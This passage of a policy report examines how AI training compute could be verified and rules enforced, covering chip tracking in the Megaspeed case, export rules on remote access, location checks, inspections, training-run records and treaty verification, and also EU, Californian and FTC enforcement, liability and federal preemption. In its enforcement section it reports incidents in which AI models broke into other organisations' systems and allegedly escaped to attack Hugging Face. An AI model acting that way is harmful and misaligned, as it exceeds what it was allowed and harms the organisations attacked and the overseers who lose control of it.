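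Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is the best public test of sales tracking so far. *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes* (Forlini, 2026) reports that American officials began investigating in May 2024 whether the company's chips were going to Chinese customers despite export controls. A year later, they formally asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December 2026 that Megaspeed had been "unwilling" to let Nvidia's staff inspect certain boxes during a site visit. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sale list after the visit, in July 2025 according to Huang or in June according to Nvidia's spokesman.

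Megaspeed continued to import chips, including at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300s, worth about $787 million, in November 2025, according to Malaysian trade records. The count that Nvidia had given American officials of chips sold to Megaspeed by its hardware partners was also 50,000 too low. Bloomberg reported both findings, and Stanciuc (2026) repeats them without having verified them in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. Nvidia told Washington that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. In an October 2026 interview, reproduced in *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026), Huang still insisted that Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips.

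These numbers are large compared with what a training run needs. If each GB300 does 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, the November shipment alone could complete Developer A's run in about 79 days. The 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's count could do more computation than that run requires in 90 days, even if they were all as slow as an H100.

None of this proves that the chips went to China. Poor paperwork at a partner company could explain a wrong count, and chips imported into Malaysia have not necessarily been diverted. But in November 2026 the American authorities confirmed that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026). A week later the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six affiliates to its Entity List, so American companies need a licence to sell to them and will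 usually not get one (Stanciuc, *US blacklists Megaspeed*, 2026). On 8 December prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert servers to China for Megaspeed and others (Oreskovic, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, 2026). Nvidia is not accused in the case, which has yet to go to trial.

Whatever the courts decide, the tracking did not work, because neither Nvidia nor the government could produce a reliable list of where the chips were. Nvidia was checking its own customer's stock, so it had a commercial reason to be easily satisfied. It also lost track of chips as they were resold, and Huang told the senators that smuggled chips probably leaked from his "customer's customer's customer". Reporters found discrepancies by checking customs records and asking the data-centre operators. A registry would have to require every reseller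 to report, and it would need inspectors who do not work for the seller and can insist on opening the boxes.

### Checks on cloud customers

Even if a chip is where the records place it, it could be training a model for someone unknown to the government. A government could require companies that rent out computing power to establish who their customers are and where large sums come from, as banks must. A cloud company can use a customer's bill to calculate the most compute that the customer could have used.

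In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any large training runs by those customers. It had not finished the regulation when President Biden left office. American export controls had a bigger gap, because the department decided in 2009 that renting out computing capacity was not an export and confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could therefore rent them in a third country.

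A rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows that gap. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on shipping chips. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to firms whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

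The rule sets "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that does 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so the limit is about 750 such chips. In 90 days they could perform 2.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, which makes the limit strict by the standards of frontier regulation. The limit also applies to several data centres together if they are linked and share work, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

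In practice, the rule requires suppliers to find out who ultimately owns the companies using the chips. American export law treats deliberately ignoring warning signs as knowledge, so a supplier would have a poor defence if it simply didn't ask. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies that use them there.

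But the customer's nationality triggers the rule, regardless of what the customer trains. An American or French laboratory could rent 39,000 chips for an undeclared run without coming under the rule. A government that wanted cloud companies to help enforce a compute threshold would need to separately require them to report any customer, wherever based, whose rented chips could pass it.

### Checking where a chip is

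A location check tests whether a chip is at its recorded location. A computer at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key built into its hardware and sends back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the response time limits how far away the chip can be. If a chip answers a computer in Singapore within two milliseconds, it is no more than about 200 kilometres away by cable. A reply from Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

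A fast reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is nearby, as long as nobody has copied its key. A slow reply is much weaker evidence that the chip is far away, because ordinary network delays can also slow replies from nearby chips. A chip in a sealed box cannot reply at all, so a missing reply is a good reason to send an inspector. In the Megaspeed case, location checks would at least have produced a list of chips that had never been switched on, although they would not have shown who was using the others.

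Nvidia has begun to require something similar. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that certain cloud providers outside the United States must use the company's Fleet Intelligence tool, which verifies the identity and location of its products for government audits. Nvidia announced this days before Huang's appearance in the Senate. The tool is useful, but Nvidia controls it and could easily change the requirement.

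Congress may soon require advanced chips to carry a mechanism for verifying their location, under the Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the idea "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him in technical discussions that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence announcement two weeks later makes Foster's account easier to believe, though a tool for cooperative customers is much simpler than one that must withstand a government trying to defeat it.

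The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose the mechanism, which could be software, hardware or periodic inspections. Because the bill doesn't require signals from the chips, the department could comply with a much weaker check than the bill's supporters have in mind.

By July 2026 lawmakers were moving to attach the Act and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures on 3 December. The compromise text released on 8 December contains all three bills (Techkoll, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*, 2026; 부산일보, *美 국방수권법안에 반도체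 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외*, 2026). As of 9 December both chambers still had to vote on it and the president had to sign it. If the compromise text keeps the one-year period and the bill becomes law this month, the duty to secure exported chips will begin by December 2027.

### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors can settle questions that remote checks leave open. They can count the racks, open servers, compare identity numbers with the registry and see whether the electricity bill fits the declared equipment. They do not have to examine every chip. If a share f of the chips on the list is missing, and inspectors look for n chips chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is

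1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5% of a site's chips are missing, an inspector who looks for 59 chips picked at random from the site's inventory has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, whether the inventory lists 5,000 chips or 500,000.

The calculation fails if the owner knows which chips the inspectors will ask for, or has time to borrow replacements. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls its inspections only "periodic", when they should be random or at very short notice. Rehman is a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, but the point is sound, and nuclear inspectors have made such inspections for years. The Commerce Department could require them in the detailed rules without a new vote.

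Even a complete count of chips does not show what they were used for. Over the past 90 days, they may have trained one large model, trained forty small ones or answered customers' questions.

### Records of a training run

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a way for inspectors to find out what the chips had been doing. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named the scheme after a language model that DeepMind had trained. It would apply to specialised data-centre chips and leave consumers' computers alone. It has several steps:

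1. The chip's built-in software occasionally takes a snapshot of the model weights in its memory and stores a short digital fingerprint of them. The fingerprint identifies the weights without revealing them.
2. The developer keeps a full record of each training run, including the code, the settings, the data and a series of saved versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read the stored fingerprints.
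4. For each fingerprint, the developer has to produce the record of the run it came from and show that the saved weights match.
5. Inspectors repeat short, randomly chosen stretches of the run to check that the recorded data and settings really lead from one saved version to the next.
6. If the record holds up, they add up the compute and compare the run with the rules.
7. Meanwhile, officials monitor the supply of chips so that nobody can build up a large stock that inspectors never see.

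If Developer A had carried out its run without declaring it, in a country with a million tracked chips, the run would have used 3.9% of them. Inspectors who read 76 chips at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one that had taken part. They would then find a fingerprint that no declared run could explain, provided that every chip had stored at least one during the 90 days.

Checking a declared run is also fairly cheap. Repeating a thousandth of Developer A's run takes 1.2 × 10^23 operations, or about three and a half days on 1,000 chips. That is a modest expense for a government and a trivial one for a developer that has spent tens of millions of dollars on the run.

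Repeating stretches of the training run is the weakest part. Two computers can do the same training step and get slightly different results, because the order in which chips add up numbers affects the rounding. Inspectors therefore have to accept small differences, and a dishonest developer might be able to hide something within them. It might also invent a plausible record of a run that never happened to cover up one that did. Shavit presented this as an open research problem. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, by Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud, made some progress later in 2023. It describes tests that caught every published method of faking such records. This is encouraging, but no large government has yet had enough reason to put effort into faking them.

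Shavit's scheme also needs the right software on the chips. Manufacturers could add it to many existing chips through an update, but the owner would have to cooperate, and the software would have to resist tampering by the owner.

### Agreements between rival states

Three studies published in 2025 examined whether states could use methods like these to check each other's compliance with a treaty. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate devices that inspectors attach to the equipment, and three on people, including whistleblowers. A state that defeated the chips' security would still have to get past the inspectors' devices and stop its engineers from reporting it. This redundancy matters because there is not yet much reason to trust any single layer.

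In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart accept that many of the ideal methods are not yet feasible, but argue that more access can often make up for missing technology. If no device can prove what a data centre is computing, inspectors can stay in the building. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues at Oxford are more optimistic about the technology, concluding that states could probably verify many kinds of agreement without speculative technical advances, even if the other side tried to cheat.

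The table gives the main methods and how close each is to use.

| Method | What it can confirm | Readiness | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, customs records, intelligence | That a large site or shipment exists | In use | Few |
| Chip registry | Who should have each chip | Technically simple; needs laws and honest resellers | Purchases and customers |
| Location checks | Roughly where a working chip is | First tools exist; untested against a hostile state | Sites of sensitive facilities |
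| Inspections | That the declared chips are present | Possible now, with the host's consent | Layout and equipment |
| Power meters and other sensors | That the activity fits the declared work | Meters exist; interpreting them needs research | Timing and scale of work |
| Taps on the network between chips | Which data passed between chips, for later checking | Needs building and testing | Potentially everything, unless encrypted |
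| Reports signed by the chip | Which program ran | Some chips have the basic features; not secure enough against their owners | Little, if the design works |
| Repeating part of a run | That the training record is true | Works in research; unproven at the frontier | Code, data and weights |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | That staff know of no hidden work | Possible now; depends on protecting them | Anything staff know |

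Inspections and interviews could start within months of an agreement. Sensors and network taps would take longer, because engineers must first develop versions that both sides trust and then install them in every large data centre. Features inside the chips would take longest, because engineers must design them into a new generation, which must then replace the old one. Growth in the world's stock of AI computing power shortens that wait. If the stock triples every year, chips sold before the change will provide a third of it after one year and a ninth after two. But that ninth would still be far more than 39,000 chips, so older hardware would need some other check for several years.

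Secrecy is probably the harder political problem. No American company will hand its training code to Chinese inspectors, and no Chinese company will hand its code to American ones. The usual answer is to have the inspectors' program check the secret material without revealing it to the inspectors. A developer could first hand over digital fingerprints of its records, so that any later change to them could be detected. The program would then run at the developer's site, on computers that both sides had examined and that had no outside connection. Only a short result, such as "matches" or "does not match", would leave the room. Afterwards the developer could destroy the computers' memory.

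American and Russian scientists worked on a similar device for checking nuclear warheads in the 1990s. It measured whether an object contained weapons plutonium and showed only a red or green light, so that inspectors learned nothing about the warhead's design. The two sides never put the device into regular use, partly because each had to trust that the other had not tampered with it. A computer that checks training runs would be far more complicated, and so harder to trust.

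### Hidden sites, old chips and finished models

Officials must find a site before they can use any method that requires access to it. A major intelligence agency would probably notice a data centre built for Developer A's run, but it would struggle to distinguish one built for a run at the EU's threshold from thousands of ordinary data centres. Supply records help because officials can use the number of chips missing from the registry to work out how much hidden computing power to look for, though not where it is.

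Developers can also spread one training run across several sites, each of which looks smaller than the whole. Training works best when the chips are close together, but engineers have become better at linking distant sites. A cloud company sees only the part of a customer's work that runs on its own machines. The American rule on remote access adds linked data centres together, but this works only if someone notices the link. If all cloud companies reported to one agency, officials could match the reports, which is a good argument for that arrangement.

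Chips sold before tracking began leave a lasting gap in verification. Companies and governments already own millions of them, and no registry can reliably locate them all. An amnesty that let owners register old chips without explaining how they got them might reduce the number unaccounted for. The problem also shrinks as old chips fail or become too slow to be worth the electricity they use, but better algorithms let a developer do more with those that remain.

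Verifying training does not cover the computing power used to run finished models. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) concentrates on unauthorised development and leaves the detection of unauthorised deployment to future research. Training and deployment are becoming harder to tell apart, because a model produces huge numbers of answers during reinforcement learning, and much of that work looks from outside like serving customers. An inspector who relied on patterns of power use or network traffic could easily mistake one for the other.

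Small developers are the hardest to monitor. Developer B's latest model took 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP in total, which about 2,300 of the older chips could supply in 90 days. To catch every run of that size, regulators would also have to monitor universities, banks and film studios. Governments may reasonably decide that the gain in safety doesn't justify that much surveillance, and look for dangerous models of that size in other ways.

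### How far the nuclear and chemical comparison goes

Treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons are the obvious models for an AI agreement. Under nuclear safeguards, a state declares its material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure it, seal containers and install cameras. The agency treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and for the most sensitive material it aims to detect a diversion within a month. An inspector checking monthly would have three chances to detect a 90-day training run.

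Nuclear inspections failed seriously in Iraq, which pursued nuclear weapons before the 1991 Gulf War while inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited the sites it had declared. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives it more access to undeclared sites, but each state chooses whether to accept it. An AI treaty that covered only declared data centres would have the same weakness.

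The chemical weapons treaty is a closer parallel to AI in one respect, since its inspectors visit ordinary commercial factories whose products have both peaceful and military uses. The inspectors follow strict confidentiality rules, and companies have tolerated their visits for decades. In 2023 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons confirmed that all declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes, had been destroyed. However, the treaty's strongest power may not deter anyone, because it is politically awkward to use. Any member can demand an inspection of a suspected site at short notice, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years, even though members accused one another of cheating.

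Computing power is easier to control than nuclear materials in some ways. Only a few factories can make the best chips, and chips go out of date within years, whereas plutonium remains usable in weapons for far longer than any treaty has lasted. But enrichment plants leave tiny particles of uranium that a cotton swab can pick up long afterwards, while a chip with an erased memory keeps no trace of what it computed. Nearly all use of AI chips is also lawful and profitable, so inspectors would be looking for a few forbidden runs among a vast amount of legitimate use. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed to train a given model every year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall in this way.

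The most awkward difference from nuclear material is that model weights can be copied. Inspectors who discover that plutonium is missing can hope to recover it. If they discover an illegal training run only after it has finished, the developer may already have sent the weights to another country, so checks have to detect such runs while they are still under way.

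## Enforcing the rules and keeping them current

Officials who discover an undeclared training run or a false safety report can do little without the power to punish or stop the developer. According to MultiState, only the state attorney general can bring a case under the state's frontier AI law in California, New York and Illinois. In the EU, the European Commission acts through its AI Office and can fine a company itself, and the company can then challenge the fine in court.

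### What a breach can cost

The table shows the maximum fine for Developer A, which has $2 billion in revenue. The state penalties come from a comparison by Latham & Watkins and the European ones from the European Commission's *Article 101*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
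| Enforceable from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; main duties January 2028 | August 2026 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Developer A, first breach | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $60 million |
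| Can victims sue under the law? | No, except whistleblowers | No | No, except whistleblowers | No, but they can complain to officials |

Repeated breaches cost more. If a court found five separate violations, Developer A could owe up to $5 million in California and $13 million in New York or Illinois.

Developer A earns $1 million in less than five hours and $60 million in about 11 days. Suppose its safety framework required it to delay a release by a month, at a cost of $50 million in sales. A $1 million penalty would not make the delay worthwhile even if the company were certain to be caught skipping it. The European maximum of $60 million would make it worthwhile only if the company thought it had at least an 83% chance of paying the full amount. Bad publicity and lost contracts probably worry a large developer more than the American penalties do.

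SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so the Act sets no fine for a smaller developer that ignores its basic duties.

European officials can fine a developer for ignoring a request for information, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. They can also require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For a company that sells one main model, withdrawing it would cost far more than the fine.

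### The AI Office's first four months

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, as planned. The unit that evaluates models then had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission had already said that it would keep relying first on "technical compliance dialogues", which are informal discussions with developers, and use its formal powers where the discussions were not enough (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*).

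The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) followed on 10 August with detailed procedures. Officials evaluating a model can demand access to its weights and source code, and can make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what they are testing. In an emergency, they can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. A company has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and the Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine.

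The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked developers how they protected their models from theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to reply.

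The most important inquiry concerns the incidents of summer 2026, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). On 9 October the Commission's panel of independent scientists held a special meeting about loss of control.

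Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But the Act also requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that arise from developing them, as well as from selling or using them. The Commission could argue that this duty makes little sense if testing is exempt. That argument seems strong for a model the company later sells, but weaker for an experimental one it never releases. If the Commission loses, the EU will have very little power over a stage at which models have already caused harm.

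A Commission spokesman warned on 11 September that officials could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By early December the Commission had announced no fine or recall under the rules for general-purpose models, which is not surprising after four months of enforcement. The EU's Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest online platforms in August 2023, and the Commission issued its first fine under it, €120 million against X, in December 2025. At the same pace, the first fine for a general-purpose model would come at the end of 2028.

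### California's case against OpenAI

No state is publicly known to have brought a case under its frontier AI law, and only California's, SB 53, is in force. In February, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, but the state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, according to Fortune (2026).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, nevertheless sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office had opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that they had escaped. He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation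 by answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). No court has yet tested these claims.

The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two much older laws rather than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and public nuisance law covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the public's health or safety. This choice is understandable, since SB 53 defines a critical safety incident so narrowly that the attack may not have been reportable.

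The older laws also offer stronger remedies. Under them, a court can order OpenAI to change how it tests models, whereas SB 53 provides only for penalties. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 per violation, for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

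The outcome of a nuisance claim is harder to predict. California cities and counties used nuisance law to obtain $305 million from paint companies to deal with lead paint, but Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to extend it to the marketing of opioids. It helps that Bonta can point to a specific attack on a specific victim, but he will still have to persuade a judge that an attack on one company's computers interfered with the rights of the public.

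### The FTC and Public Citizen

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, began an inquiry in summer 2026. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the investigation could bring significant costs and change how the company designs its models.

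The agency relies on its power to stop unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Deception is probably the easier case to make because developers publish so many statements about safety. SB 53 helps by requiring more such statements, though a vague promise is hard to prove false.

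For a first offence of this kind, the FTC usually can't impose a fine. It typically negotiates an order that binds the company for 20 years, and each breach can then cost the company more than $50,000. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking a 2012 order. The inquiry could therefore eventually produce detailed, enforceable duties for Anthropic or OpenAI, but it had not led to a public complaint against either company by early December.

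On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the non-profits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

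The case is at an early stage and faces more obstacles than Bonta's. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law have had to show that the practice cost them money or property. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes meet this test if it diverted staff and resources to deal with the practice. Even if the non-profits meet the test, they would have to convince a judge to halt an industry's research over harm that has mostly not happened, when the legislature has chosen to require disclosure instead. They are more likely to obtain internal documents, or perhaps a narrower order, than to stop development.

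### Making developers pay for harm

Liability could give developers a reason to be careful without an official having to specify what careful means. A victim suing for negligence must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable precautions. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm even if it was careful. Companies that use explosives in the United States are generally held to this standard.

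The main argument for liability is that a developer knows more about its models than any regulator does and can find the cheapest ways to make them safe. Liability also needs no compute threshold, so it can apply to Developer B. And it compensates victims, whereas a fine goes to the government.

The main argument against relying on liability is that a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets. Suppose Developer A has assets of $3 billion, and each year there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its model will cause $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $3 million because it can lose no more than its assets. It would therefore refuse to spend $5 million a year on a precaution that removed the risk, even though society would save $10 million a year. The problem is worse for Developer B, which has far fewer assets.

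Compulsory insurance would reduce this gap. American nuclear operators have had to carry insurance since 1957 and must share the cost of a large accident at any operator's plant. But insurers have little experience with AI accidents, so they would struggle to set a price. Courts could also impose extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become disasters too large to compensate, as Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). This might apply to events like the Hugging Face attack, but a judge would have to estimate the cost of a disaster that did not occur.

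Developers object that open-ended liability would discourage harmless releases too, especially of open weights, because publishers can't control how others use them. Victims of an attack may also struggle to bring a claim, because they may never find out which model the attacker used, let alone prove that the attack would have failed without it.

European product liability law has become somewhat more favourable to victims. New rules, which member states had to adopt by 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and let courts presume a defect when a company withholds evidence. They cover death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but only for individuals, so a company such as Hugging Face could not claim under them. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. In Congress, the SAFE AI Act outline would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions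 against others.

Liability seems best suited to harms like that attack, where the victim and the developer are both known and the developer can afford to pay. It would come too late for a pandemic, so governments would still need rules that apply before the harm occurs.

### Who should make the rules in the United States

The federal government could override the American state laws through preemption, which normally requires an act of Congress or a rule from an agency that Congress has given the necessary power. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

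On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered onerous. States with laws on the list risked losing some federal broadband money. The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies, to consider overriding state laws with a national reporting standard for AI models. Crowell & Moring doubts in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) that such a standard would survive in court without a clear mandate from Congress. California's law stayed in force, and Illinois passed its own seven months after the order.

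In June 2026 two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, put forward a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which combined federal rules for frontier developers with a three-year freeze on state AI regulation. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called it the best chance yet for significant federal action, but industry groups, civil society and labour organisations opposed it. The effect of the freeze depends on when the federal duties begin. If they took 18 months to start, half the freeze would pass with no federal duties and no new state ones.

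People who want one national rule have a serious argument about laws on how people use AI, which differ a great deal between states, but a weaker one about laws on frontier developers. They say that fifty sets of requirements would waste engineers' time and hurt start-ups most, and that Californian legislators shouldn't decide how a company in Texas builds software for customers in Ohio. But the three state laws on frontier developers are nearly identical, a convergence OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", and they apply mainly to large companies. A developer that meets the shortest reporting deadline satisfies all three.

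Supporters of state laws argue that states can try out ideas and let others copy what works. Illinois's audits, for example, will give Congress evidence about whether auditors can do the job. Bonta has warned against giving Congress sole authority when it has been deadlocked over data protection and AI, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). State trials are hard to contain, since developers release the same model everywhere and a mistake in one state's law can affect the whole country. But so far, only states have imposed lasting duties on frontier developers in the United States.

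The federal debate has since moved in the states' favour, as the three main proposals from late 2026 would all leave stronger state laws in place. Trahan, who had helped write the freeze in June, sponsors one of them. This approach removes the risk that Congress will replace a working state law with a weaker one, but it denies companies the main thing they wanted in return for federal regulation, so Republican votes may be hard to find.

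### Ways to update a rule

A fixed compute threshold soon covers the wrong models, so it will have to be changed. The quickest way is to let officials change the figure themselves. The AI Act allows the Commission to amend its 10^25 FLOP threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a few months. American export controls show how useful such a power can be. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted chips partly by how fast they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia soon designed a version for China that exchanged data just slowly enough to comply, and a year after the original restrictions the department rewrote the test without waiting for Congress.

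Delegating the power to update a rule doesn't help if officials don't use it. The Commission has no deadline for changing its threshold, so governments and companies can keep the old figure in place by objecting to every new one. Officials under pressure may also make the rule too weak, with less public debate than a legislature would have.

A scheduled review, such as the yearly one that SB 53 requires, at least forces someone to look at the rule, but it does not ensure a decision. Since 1977, for example, Congress has required the US Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air-quality standards every five years. The agency still left its 1978 limit for lead unchanged until 2008, when it cut the limit by 90%.

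Expiry dates put more pressure on legislators, because the law ends unless they renew it. But a useful law can end by accident. In July 2023 Congress let the federal programme for securing high-risk chemical plants lapse after one senator blocked a quick renewal, although the House had voted for it by 409 to 1. Inspectors lost the power to check security against terrorism at about 3,200 sites. An expiry date is safer for a restriction on regulators, such as the proposed freeze on state laws, than for a rule that protects the public.

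Lawmakers can also refer to standards that someone else writes and updates. Under the AI Act, a company that follows approved European technical standards for high-risk systems is presumed to comply with the matching legal duties. Engineers can revise a standard without reopening the statute. But the standards were late, which helped delay the duties. Companies also supply many of the experts on standards committees, so they can influence how demanding the rules are.

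Illinois uses a similar method to stay in line with federal rules. According to Latham & Watkins, the state's emergency agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as substantially equivalent, and developers can then comply with that instead, which would spare them duplicate work. But if a later president weakened the guidance, Illinois's own standard would weaken too unless the state noticed and withdrew the designation.

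A legislature can offset some of these weaknesses by combining methods. For example, the EU could require the Commission to decide on the compute threshold every year. If the Commission missed the deadline, a formula would change the threshold automatically, so delay would not keep an outdated number in place. Companies and governments would still fight over the formula, and one based only on the largest training runs would raise the threshold and leave Developer B even further below it.
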